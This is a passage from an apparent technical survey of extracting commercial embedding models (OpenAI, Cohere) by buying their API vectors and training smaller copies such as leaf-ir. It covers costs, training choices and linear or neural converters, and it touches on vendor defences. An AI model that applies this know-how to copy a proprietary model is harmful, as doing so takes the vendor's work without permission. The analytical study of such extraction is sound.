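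Vujanic and Rückstieß trained in batches of 32 for 30 passes, or about 6 million updates. In the 2025 version of their study, Tamber and colleagues used batches of 256 and gave their BERT large copies about 1.4 million updates. Small batches seem to suit this training. After one pass through the LEAF texts, the average distance from the target was 0.42 with batches of 32 and 0.46 with batches of 256. But the run with larger batches made only an eighth as many updates, so longer training might narrow the difference.

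Each copy took at most 100 hours on one A100, or $130 at the $1.30 an hour that Tamber and colleagues paid in 2024.

### Search with leaf-ir

The target for leaf-ir was arctic-embed-m-v1.5, which has 109 million parameters. On 14 BEIR tests, leaf-ir averages 53.9 nDCG@10, which is 96.1 percent of the target's 56.1. When leaf-ir encodes only the queries and the target encodes the documents, the average is 54.8, or 97.7 percent. On an ordinary two-core server, leaf-ir encodes queries about seven times as fast as the target. Before LEAF, *EmbedDistill* (2023) recommended keeping the target's document encoder and training only a smaller query encoder.

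The Arctic-Embed family already included a model of leaf-ir's size, arctic-embed-xs, which averages 50.9. According to Vujanic and Rückstieß, it was trained with the same procedure and data as their larger target. Training a small model to imitate the target therefore gave a score 3 points higher than training one the way the target was trained.

They conclude that small models can imitate a good arrangement of vectors more easily than they can build one. In contrastive training, a model learns only which texts belong closer together and which farther apart, and has to work out each text's position from millions of such comparisons. A copy gets each text's finished position from the target. Akram and colleagues also found that imitation beat plain contrastive training for small encoders. However, leaf-ir and arctic-embed-xs differ in their training texts as well as their training methods,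 so the method may not account for all 3 points.

The copy also performs well in absolute terms. On the ten tests used earlier to compare Arctic-Embed with the commercial services, leaving out those related to its training data, leaf-ir averages 49.8, compared with 49.9 for Cohere's service and 50.1 for OpenAI's. The BERT large copies of those two services are 15 times the size of leaf-ir but average only 44.9 and 45.7.

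### Classification, clustering and similarity with leaf-mt

Classification and similarity scores are available for the other copy, leaf-mt, but not for the copies of the commercial models. Its target was mxbai-embed-large-v1, a public encoder with 335 million parameters. The table gives average scores on the main task types in the second English version of MTEB, with MiniLM-L6-v2 for comparison.

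| Task | Number of tests | MiniLM-L6-v2 | leaf-mt | Target | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8 | 69.3 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 97% |
| Clustering | 8 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 98% |
| Deciding whether two texts match | 3 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 97% |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 98% |
| Search | 10 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 55.4 | 85% |

Vujanic and Rückstieß report that leaf-mt keeps 95.8 percent of its target's quality, averaged across all task types. The loss is much larger in search, which depends on the exact order of close neighbors. Using leaf-mt only for queries recovers much of that loss, raising the search score from 47.3 to 51.8.

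Classification and similarity may also take far fewer texts to copy than search does. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TALAS*, copied the public encoder Qwen3-Embedding-4B into BERT base with only 15,000 sentences, which OpenAI would encode for a few cents. They also trained BERT on the same sentences without the target's vectors, a comparison missing from the commercial studies. These are the averages over three classification tests and three similarity tests:

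| Encoder | Classification | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base before training | 66.9 | 28.1 |
| BERT base trained without the target's vectors | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| BERT base copy | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Target | 78.3 | 84.3 |

The copy matches its target at classification, but BERT was already close to the target before training. On similarity, BERT was nearly useless before training, and training on the target's vectors added 11.5 points over training on the sentences alone. The sentences came, without their labels, from three of the test datasets, which somewhat inflates the results. On the six datasets that contributed no sentences, including some that test whether two texts match, the copy averaged 96 percent of the target's score.

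### Which texts and losses helped

Queries helped more than documents, and both together helped most, but each run made only a single training pass. Vujanic and Rückstieß evaluated these runs on a small MS MARCO test, and half a million of their training queries also came from MS MARCO, so the advantage of queries over documents could be smaller on other material.

The choice of documents may matter too. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) describes a small Google encoder trained to match vectors from a larger one, Gemini Embedding. The training data included passages that look relevant to a query but don't answer it, and the paper reports that matching Gemini Embedding's vectors for these passages substantially improved the copy. A copier of a commercial model could find such passages with a free keyword search and buy vectors for them.

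Extra losses did not help LEAF. Vujanic and Rückstieß added losses from three older methods of compressing language models. These push the copy's inner layers or attention patterns (the weights a model gives to other tokens when it processes each one) to resemble the target's. After one training pass, the copy scored 60.7 on the small MS MARCO test with the distance loss alone and between 53.7 and 55.3 with the extra losses. One pass and a small test are weak evidence that the extra losses would do harm in a full run. The result is still convenient for anyone copying a commercial model, because an API doesn't reveal the target's inner layers.

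Dao and colleagues did get better results from additions to the training, but their additions need only the target's final vectors. They trained several of the copy's upper layers, instead of only the last one, to match the target's vector, and encouraged neighboring layers to represent the same texts as similar. They also changed the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. At each step, it first moves the weights a little in a direction that increases the loss, then computes the correction from there. This favors weights that still work after small changes, but roughly doubles the training time.

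The new optimizer raised the BERT copy's average over all nine tests from 75.8 to 78.8. It made almost no difference with a different target and a copy of 66 million parameters. The optimizer is meant to prevent memorization, which can easily happen when a copy is trained repeatedly on the same 15,000 sentences. Memorization is less of a risk with millions of texts, which may be why LEAF does well without this optimizer.

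### How much error a search tolerates

Leaf-ir's vectors remain an average distance of about 0.3 from its target's, which is an angle of 17 degrees. An example from Vujanic and Rückstieß helps explain how search can still work with an error of that size. They searched 100,000 news articles for "best marvel movie". When leaf-ir encoded only the query, the cosines of the articles that stayed in the top ten changed by at most 0.018. When it encoded the articles as well, one cosine rose by 0.059, which moved that article from fourth place to second. In that second case, nine of the target's ten articles still remained in the list. The top article was the same because it led the others by 0.07, more than either set of errors could overcome.

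The robustness margin, the amount of copying error that causes no measurable loss in search quality, is an extrapolation from saved versions of leaf-ir. Vujanic and Rückstieß scored those versions on NanoBEIR, a reduced version of BEIR with small document collections, and the margin could be narrower in a collection of millions of documents. The error also varies between texts, which the average does not show. The distance was 0.20 for the query "benefits of oxygen pills" but 0.52 for the title of a technical paper on data mining. Technical terms, foreign languages and program code were the hardest to copy, and all three were rare in the training texts. A company with a specialized collection should therefore measure the error on its own texts.

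A close copy also inherits some useful properties without training for them. The target of leaf-ir had special training that packs the most important information into the first numbers of each vector, so that users can cut off the rest, as OpenAI's customers can. Shortened vectors from leaf-ir lose quality at almost the same rate as the target's. The reason is simple. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences at each position, so dropping positions can only reduce it:

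‖s₁…ₖ − t₁…ₖ‖ ≤ ‖s − t‖

Here the subscripts mean that only the first k numbers of each vector are kept. Truncating a vector also reduces its length, so the relative error can grow, but not by much if the first k numbers account for most of the original length.

Rounding the numbers in the vectors also degrades the copy about as much as the target. A vector of 768 numbers normally takes 3,072 bytes. Storing each number in one byte reduces this to 768 bytes, and keeping only the signs reduces it to 96. Vectors from a copy of text-embedding-3-large could probably be shortened, as the original's can, provided that the copy kept its final linear layer. Nothing would cause the important numbers to come first in the averaged vector before that layer.

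### Why leaf-ir kept more than the commercial copies

The BERT large copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models kept 89 percent of the services' BEIR scores, compared with 96 percent for leaf-ir. The two studies used slightly different tests, but that isn't the explanation. On the 13 BEIR tests they have in common, the shares are almost unchanged:

| Copy | Parameters | Target's average nDCG@10 | Share kept, encoding both | Share kept, queries only |
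|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf-ir | 23 million | 56.9 | 96% | 98% |
| Copy of Cohere's model | 340 million | 55.4 | 88% | 98% |
| Copy of OpenAI's model | 340 million | 54.9 | 89% | 91% |

In query-only use, the Cohere copy is as faithful as leaf-ir. It does worse only when encoding documents, although it trained on more documents than leaf-ir did. Those documents were all short web passages, and this lack of variety plausibly explains the gap. Other factors must also matter, because leaf-mt trained on the same varied texts as leaf-ir and lost far more.

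The two LEAF copies, leaf-ir and leaf-mt, come closest to a test of how much the target matters. They are the same size, were trained the same way, and were both scored on four search tests: ArguAna, FiQA, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS, which is about scientific papers. Their targets have nearly the same average score on these tests, 52.0 for leaf-ir's and 52.3 for leaf-mt's, but leaf-ir keeps 95 percent of its target's score and leaf-mt only 80 percent. The target of leaf-mt is three times as large, serves more purposes and produces vectors of varying length, and any of these could make it harder to imitate.

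A higher-scoring target doesn't necessarily produce a better copy. In *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages*, Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026) tried four public targets for EuroDense, an encoder for nine languages. Pplx-Embed-v1-4B gave the best results, even though another target, INF-Retriever-v1, scored higher in their own search tests.

Dadas and colleagues also provide the best evidence on the effect of model size. They trained six Polish encoders, called PolDense, on vectors from BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, which has about 9 billion parameters and an average score of 63.3 on 41 Polish search tests.

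| Size of copy | Average nDCG@10 | Share of the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 50.1 | 79% |
| 32 million | 56.1 | 89% |
| 68 million | 59.0 | 93% |
| 150 million | 61.1 | 97% |
| 400 million | 63.2 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 64.1 | 101% |

These scores include a final round of contrastive training, which added 1.4 to 3.1 points. The earlier rounds also trained the copies to reproduce the target's pattern of similarities, so the scores don't come from vector matching alone. Even so, a 400-million-parameter copy scored very close to a target more than 20 times its size. The commercial copies, with 340 million parameters, were probably large enough to keep more than 89 percent.

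Leaf-ir differs from the commercial copies in training texts, target, size, number of updates and form of the loss, and no published experiment separates the effects of these differences. One useful test would be to train a copy of leaf-ir's target on MS MARCO texts alone, which requires no paid queries. If the copy's score fell to about 89 percent of the target's, the narrow range of texts would be the likely cause. Another test would be to buy OpenAI's vectors for the LEAF texts, which would cost roughly $270 at the normal price with documents cut to 512 tokens.

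### When more imitation stops helping

A copy can reach a point where further imitation no longer improves it. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua et al., 2026) describes a Google encoder for text, images, audio and video that learned from Gemini Embedding 2, a larger Google model. After long training to imitate the larger model, a trial version scored 52.27 on a test of images, video and pictures of document pages. More imitation left the score at 52.28, while about the same amount of computing spent on contrastive training raised it to 55.46. All of the gain was on images and video.

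Vera and colleagues explain that the target's arrangement of vectors is not the best one for a smaller model. This is compatible with the LEAF result, since imitation can give a small model a better starting point than it could find alone, even if further training improves on it. But the contrastive stage also added new, higher-quality examples, which may explain part of the improvement. This stage also no longer trains the encoder to match the target's vectors, so a copier who wants query-only use would have to stop before it or keep the document vectors fixed during it, as Gupta and colleagues did.

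Imitation can also make a good encoder worse. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes an attempt to improve b1ade-embed, a finished encoder with 335 million parameters, by training it on vectors from the somewhat larger gte-large-en-v1.5. The texts were Wikipedia articles and natural-language-inference sentences. Accuracy at detecting toxic comments rose from 67.9 to 75.0 percent, but average scores fell in every category of MTEB, and the developers kept the original. They had compressed the target's vectors before training, which may have discarded useful information. Their texts were also less varied than LEAF's.

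The strongest small encoders now combine imitation with other training. Akram and colleagues trained two models first on the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-4B and then on examples for particular tasks. Jina AI reports scores on version 2 of the English MTEB benchmark of 71.0 for the smaller model (*jina-embeddings-v5-text-nano*, 2026) and 71.7 for the larger one (*jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*, 2026). In MongoDB's announcement of LEAF, Vujanic and Rückstieß list OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large lower, at 66.4, on the same benchmark.

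## Starting from a public model

Leaf-ir and the copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's models all began as public models that someone else had trained. The starting model determines how much the target's vectors still have to teach, and so perhaps how many of them a copier has to buy. A copier has four main options:

| Starting point | What it can already do | What the target's vectors must teach |
|---|---|---|
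| Random weights | Nothing | The language, which texts are related, and where the target puts them |
| A public language model, such as BERT | Recognize words, grammar and many facts | Which texts are related, and where the target puts them |
| A public embedding model, such as Contriever | Also give related texts nearby vectors | Where the target puts them |
| A public embedding model left unchanged, with a small trained map on top | The same | How to convert one encoder's vectors into the other's |

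Random weights are a poor starting point for a text encoder, because BERT is free and has already been trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. By comparison, the 8.7 million MS MARCO texts contain only about 640 million tokens.

BERT has learned a lot about language, but its averaged vectors represent meaning poorly. In tests by Dao and colleagues, this showed in its low similarity score before training. A public embedding model has already learned to place related texts close together, but its vectors point in directions unrelated to the target's. The copy's output layer can correct much of this mismatch by itself, because rotating every vector in the same way is a linear operation. The rest of the network then only has to change where the two encoders differ in which texts they place close together.

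### Contriever against plain BERT

Contriever was trained on unlabeled text to give similar vectors to two excerpts of the same document. Tamber and colleagues started their 2024 full-data copies from Contriever and described the gain over plain BERT as slight. Their 2025 copies started from plain BERT base and scored marginally higher on BEIR than the 2024 copies, with 45.9 against 45.3 for copies of Cohere's model and 43.5 against 43.3 for copies of OpenAI's.

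The comparison shows that with 8.7 million pairs and long training, a copier doesn't need to start from an embedding model. We can't conclude that Contriever made the copies worse, because the training changed too. The 2025 runs used batches of 256 texts instead of 575, so 50 passes through the data gave about 1.7 million updates instead of 750,000. Plain BERT may have needed the extra updates to catch up.

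Starting from a public embedding model such as Contriever should help most when pairs are scarce, because the copy then has the fewest examples from which to learn which texts are related. Tamber and colleagues didn't test this, because they used plain BERT for all their runs with 100,000 to 400,000 pairs. Cohere has published suitable vectors, and two runs on 100,000 of them, one starting from BERT and one from Contriever, would cost about $9 in total GPU time. If starting from Contriever helped, a five-dollar copy would score higher than the published one.

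LEAF doesn't answer the question either. Vujanic and Rückstieß call their starting model MiniLM-L6-v2 and cite the 2020 paper on MiniLM, a compressed language model. But their results table uses the same name for a public embedding model that averages 42.3 on BEIR. The download page for their copy, MongoDB's *mdbr-leaf-ir*, lists the starting model as "microsoft/MiniLM-L6-v2", which could mean either one. If it was the embedding model, leaf-ir had a considerable head start. Either way, the size of any advantage is unknown because Vujanic and Rückstieß didn't train a second copy from a different starting model. They write that the copy has to be completely reoriented to match the target's vectors, and after 6 million updates little of the original arrangement may remain.

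One attempt to copy an OpenAI model definitely started from an embedding model. Hugging Face user Kabumbus took leaf-mt, the multi-task LEAF copy, and trained it on about 3.5 million vectors from text-embedding-3-small. The resulting model, *Distilled Embedding Model (1536-d)*, produces vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to 0.54 to OpenAI's. That is an angle of nearly 60 degrees, compared with about 17 degrees between leaf-ir's vectors and its target's. Kabumbus recommends using the copy for both queries and documents, because rankings can get worse when the copy embeds the queries and OpenAI's model embeds the documents.

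This poor match is probably due more to the training than to the starting model. Kabumbus froze all but the output layer and the last two blocks of the network to preserve what leaf-mt had learned. leaf-mt had learned from English, but many of the training texts were sentences in other languages. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.001. Tamber and colleagues used 0.00004 and found that higher values made training unstable. Kabumbus also gave the new output layer random weights, so the first updates made badly scaled changes to blocks that already worked well. A copier could avoid this by fitting the output layer alone before training the whole network.

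Tamber and colleagues expect a more recent large language model to be a better starting point than BERT, especially if the target was also built from one. They think it might need fewer pairs. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested only BERT and Contriever. A copy built from a large language model would be slower and more expensive to run than one built from BERT.

### The shared-ancestry explanation

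Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model took fewer pairs to copy than OpenAI's because it began as BERT, like their copies. Its tokenizer type and 512-token limit match BERT's, and its vectors are as long as BERT large's. They think OpenAI's model, whose token limit and vectors are much longer, probably began as something else, perhaps a large language model of the kind behind chatbots or the encoder half of Google's T5. Their guess about OpenAI's model is less certain, because other developers have adapted BERT to longer texts.

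Starting from the same public model as the target could help because two models with the same tokenizer split an unusual word into the same pieces. If they also started from the same weights, they may still compute many of the same things internally, so the copy would need smaller changes. *SimTDE* (Xie et al., 2023) goes further by starting from the target's own weights and removing some layers. An API customer doesn't have the target's weights, but could start from BERT large if Cohere did.

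Only a copy the size of BERT large could share Cohere's original weights, because Google trained BERT base and BERT large separately. So if shared weights were important, moving from BERT base to BERT large should help the Cohere copy more than the OpenAI copy. The average BEIR scores from the 2025 version show the opposite:

| What the copy encodes | Cohere, BERT base | Cohere, BERT large | OpenAI, BERT base | OpenAI, BERT large |
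|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 51.5 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Documents only | 46.2 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Both | 45.9 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| Nothing (the service itself) | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

Starting from the larger model improved the OpenAI copy more than the Cohere copy in every row. The Cohere copy had little room to improve when it encoded only queries, but when it encoded both queries and documents, it was still 6.9 points below the service and gained only 1.2 points.

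The table also shows that Cohere's query vectors are much easier to copy than OpenAI's, but its document vectors are not. With BERT large encoding only the documents, the OpenAI copy keeps 95 percent of the service's score and the Cohere copy keeps 90 percent. A shared ancestor should make both queries and documents easier to copy. The small-sample results still clearly favor Cohere, and its copy may have learned documents less well because of something in how Cohere's model treats them, but ancestry looks like a partial explanation at best.

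Vector length is another possible cause. A BERT base copy has 768 directions, three-quarters as many as Cohere's space but only one-quarter as many as OpenAI's. OpenAI's vectors still work when shortened, so a copier could test this without buying anything, by training on only the first 1,024 numbers of each stored vector. If the shortened vectors were as easy to copy as Cohere's, length would be the likely cause.

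The vendors' training data could also matter. If Cohere's model had trained heavily on MS MARCO or similar web searches, a copy might learn its behavior on those texts more easily. OpenAI's model could also be much larger. Neither company has disclosed enough to check. Experiments with public targets suggest that having a different base model from the target doesn't greatly hinder a copy that is large enough and trained on plenty of text. For example, the 400-million-parameter Polish encoder that Dadas and colleagues trained matched the search score of a target based on Google's Gemma.

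Some evidence suggests that tokenizers matter. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a linear map to feed the output of one language model's final layer into the part of another that picks the next token. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the resulting text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split a text identically. The effect on embeddings could be much weaker, because that part of a language model works directly with tokens and an encoder's output contains none.

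A direct test would copy two public targets, one that began as BERT and one that didn't, and would copy each target twice, from two different starting models of the same size. All the vectors would be free because the targets are public. If each target were easiest to copy from its own ancestor, the explanation would be right.

### Keeping the base model secret

Tamber and colleagues advise vendors to build on a model that attackers can't easily guess, ideally a unique or customized one, and not to reveal details such as the tokenizer unnecessarily. The first part is easy to follow if the vendor is already choosing among several good base models, but training a custom model from scratch is expensive. A public tokenizer is also useful to customers who want to count tokens before paying for them.

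The protection is likely to be small. An attacker who has stored 100,000 pairs can try different starting models without sending any more queries. At $4.44 per run, trying ten models the size of BERT base would cost about $44. The attacker only needs a model that gives a low error on held-back texts, even if it isn't the vendor's base model. A copier can also achieve a lot without a good guess. The base of OpenAI's model is unknown and probably isn't BERT, yet the BERT large copy kept as large a share of the original's BEIR score as the copy of Cohere's model did.

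Keeping the base model secret might still raise the number of pairs an attacker needs. If the whole difference between the two vendors came from the base model, an attacker who didn't know the base would have to buy millions of pairs instead of a few hundred thousand, spending $80 instead of $4 at current prices.

### Leaving the public encoder unchanged

The cheapest option is to keep every weight of a public encoder and train only a map from its vectors to the target's. The simplest map is linear, and a copier can compute the best one directly. Let each row of a grid X hold the public encoder's vector for one text, and let the same row of T hold the target's vector. The map M that makes the total squared error Σ‖xᵢM − tᵢ‖² as small as possible is

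M = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀT

This is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a straight line through points on a chart. It needs no GPU and no repeated passes through the data. OpenAI's vectors for 10,000 passages of MS MARCO length would cost 10 cents. With fewer than 768 texts, a map can generally reproduce every training vector exactly and still be useless on new texts.

Suppose two encoders give these two-number vectors to the bicycle and cooking texts:

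| Text | Public encoder | Target | After the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I fix a flat tire? | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.93, 0.54) |
| Repairing a punctured bicycle tube | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.44, 0.88) |
| A recipe for lentil soup | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.50, 0.75) |

Here XᵀX has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36), and XᵀT has rows (1.28, 1.24) and (−0.24, 1.28). The formula gives M with rows (0.928, 0.536) and (−0.504, 0.752). The converted vectors have cosines of 0.993, 0.984 and 0.999 with the target's. Comparing the converted tire question with the target's own document vectors gives a score of 0.92 for the tube text and −0.12 for the soup recipe, which is the right ranking.

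No linear map can match all three texts exactly. In the public encoder, the tube text's vector is 0.8 times the tire question's plus 0.6 times the soup's, and a linear map always preserves such a relation. A map that converts the tire question and the soup correctly must therefore send the tube text to (0.28, 0.96), about 21 degrees from its vector in the target. The tire and tube texts are closer together in the target than in the public encoder, and the least-squares map spreads the resulting error over all three texts.

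A rotation or reflection, called an orthogonal map, is more restricted because it keeps every length and angle, and therefore every dot product. It would exactly repair the copy that shifts all its numbers one place to the right. It can't work perfectly in this example, because the tire and tube texts have a dot product of 0.8 in one encoder and 0.96 in the other. According to *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), whether an orthogonal map can align two encoders depends on how well the encoders agree on the dot products between pairs of texts.

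### Linear maps and classification

Gorbett and Jana fitted linear maps, each with a constant offset, between vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Cohere, Google's Gemini and two open encoders. They trained a classifier on the target encoder's vectors, fixed its weights, and then gave it vectors converted from another encoder, so it could not adapt to errors in the conversion.

The losses were often small. On SST2, a film-review sentiment task, a classifier built for OpenAI's vectors was right 93.0 percent of the time with those vectors and 92.4 percent with converted Cohere vectors. Converting Gemini's vectors to Cohere's lowered accuracy more, from 97.0 to 91.2 percent on TREC question classification and from 65.0 to 56.8 percent on natural-language inference. The TREC task sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for and is separate from the TREC search tests.

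In all these tests, Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on training texts from the same task. They also tried fitting it on Wikipedia text and film reviews instead, with no texts from the task or with only 128. These are the results for converting vectors from the open encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B to OpenAI's:

| Task | OpenAI's own vectors | Map from the task's texts | Map from unrelated text | Unrelated text plus 128 task texts |
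|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, TREC | 96.0 | 95.6 | 58.4 | 83.6 |
| Encyclopedia topics, DBpedia | 99.0 | 98.7 | 66.7 | 95.8 |
| News topics, AG News | 92.6 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.2 |

They conclude that the relation between two encoders is largely independent of the task, which seems too strong. On TREC, a map fitted on unrelated text does far better than guessing, which would be right about 17 percent of the time, but it loses 38 points. Least squares can only fit the map along directions in which the training texts vary, and short questions differ from one another in ways that encyclopedia articles and film reviews may hardly show.

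A copier should fit the map on texts like those the map will have to convert. The 128 extra texts raised accuracy by 25 points on TREC and 29 on DBpedia, and vectors for 128 short texts cost a small fraction of a cent.

A map also can't supply knowledge that the source lacks. Gorbett and Jana found this with language models answering multiple-choice questions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 42 percent on its own, but only 28 percent when its final layer fed the output stage of a larger Qwen model. The Qwen model scored 70 percent on its own and 69 percent through the Llama model's output stage. Copiers usually want to map a small public encoder to a strong commercial one, which is the less favorable direction.

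### Linear maps and search

A linear map's errors show up much more in search than in classification. In *Transform Before You Query*, He, Fei and colleagues (2025) wanted to let customers search a vendor's database without revealing their queries. The customer encodes the query with a small public encoder, converts the vector, and sends only the converted vector. This is query-only use with an unchanged encoder. Their target was gtr-t5-base, a public encoder that stood in for the vendor's, and they fitted the maps on a fifth of the passages in NQ.

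The table gives Recall@100, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a MiniLM encoder with 23 million parameters encodes the queries. The nonlinear map is a small neural network.

| Test | Target itself | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 97.3 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Quora | 99.8 | 92.0 | 98.9 |
| SCIDOCS | 75.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| SciFact | 86.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| NQ | 90.7 | 57.2 | 84.8 |

He and colleagues report that recall generally falls by less than 5 percent, but this is true only of the nonlinear map on the four smaller collections. On NQ, the nonlinear map loses 5.9 points. The linear map loses between 6 and 34 points, and it does even worse near the top of the list. On NQ, the target puts a relevant passage in the first five results for 63 percent of the queries, compared with 24 percent for the linear map.

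This is probably partly because He and colleagues fitted the maps on passages and then used them on questions, the same kind of mismatch that hurt the classifiers. They didn't try a linear map fitted on a few thousand questions, which might do much better.

The largest version of the nonlinear map takes up 105.5 megabytes, or about 26 million weights at four bytes each. That is more than the MiniLM encoder has, so a copier could train the encoder itself instead. A penalty in the loss kept the converted vectors from coming too close to the target's, because a vendor could reconstruct the query from an accurate vector. A copier would leave out the penalty, which might improve the results.

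Copies with all their weights trained lose less in the same situation. When the 2025 BERT base copies encoded only the queries on NQ, Recall@100 fell from 95.6 to 95.4 for Cohere and from 95.7 to 91.8 for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the targets and training texts were different, but the linear map lost far more, at 33.5 points.

### Why converters need more than regression

In *Embedding-Converter*, Yoon and Arık (2025) trained neural networks to convert one encoder's vectors into another's, keeping both encoders fixed. They found that minimizing only the distance to the target's vector wasn't enough, so they added other terms to the loss. Vujanic and Rückstieß found that distance alone worked best. They believe the results differ because they trained the whole copy, while Yoon and Arık trained only the converter.

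This explanation is plausible. A fixed encoder discards some of the information in each text. If it gives two documents the same vector and the target doesn't, no converter can separate them. Training the whole network allows it to learn the distinction from the text itself. Extra loss terms can't recover lost information, but they can change which errors remain. If a converter can't avoid large errors, they do less harm when they don't change the order of near neighbors. Leaf-ir's errors were small enough that search still worked well, so extra loss terms had less room to help.

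Encoders also differ in a way that a single linear map can't correct. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, measured distances between the same pairs of texts in OpenAI's vectors and in those of an open Mistral-based encoder. For texts that were close together, the correlation between the two sets of distances was above 0.8 on ArguAna. For texts far apart, it dropped to nearly zero, so the two encoders place the same texts near each other but arrange these groups differently.

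Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. Contrastive training pulls matching texts together and spreads everything else out. Under some simplifying assumptions, any two encoders that do this as well as possible around a given text x satisfy

‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖ ≈ κ ‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖

for texts y close to x, where f₁ and f₂ are the two encoders. The scale κ can differ from one region to another if the training treats some kinds of text as more variable than others. The result doesn't cover distant texts. A linear map stretches the whole space in the same way, so it can't enlarge one neighborhood and shrink another. A neural network can, which helps explain why the nonlinear maps did so much better at search.

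This flexibility makes a neural network less reliable on unfamiliar texts, because little constrains its output where it had no training data. *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation* (2026) describes tests on 10 embedding models in 90 pairings, and reports that existing converters become unreliable on texts unlike their training data. Errors also grow when a user chains conversions, for example from one retired model to its successor and then to another vendor's model.

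### Converting the stored documents instead

A converter can also work in the opposite direction, turning the vendor's vectors into those of a public encoder. The owner of a large collection would convert every stored document vector once, then encode new queries with the unchanged public encoder. Yoon and Arık built their converter for a similar purpose, to let users change models without re-encoding a whole dataset. Someone whose vendor is retiring a model could do this instead of training a copy.

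Converting the stored document embeddings into a public encoder's space allows the use of a strong encoder and leaves queries free of conversion error. However, each document then carries its own conversion error, which in a large collection can do more harm than errors in the queries. An owner who still has the original texts can avoid this by re-encoding them with the public encoder.

Conversion may even be possible without any pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between encoders using only unmatched collections of vectors from each, with no access to the source encoder. They report high cosine similarity between the translated vectors and the true ones. A copier with an API account doesn't need this, because 10,000 pairs cost 10 cents. It would matter more to an owner who has lost the texts and whose vendor has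 shut the model down, since nobody can then make new pairs. Without the texts, though, the owner would have trouble checking whether the translated vectors still gave good search results.
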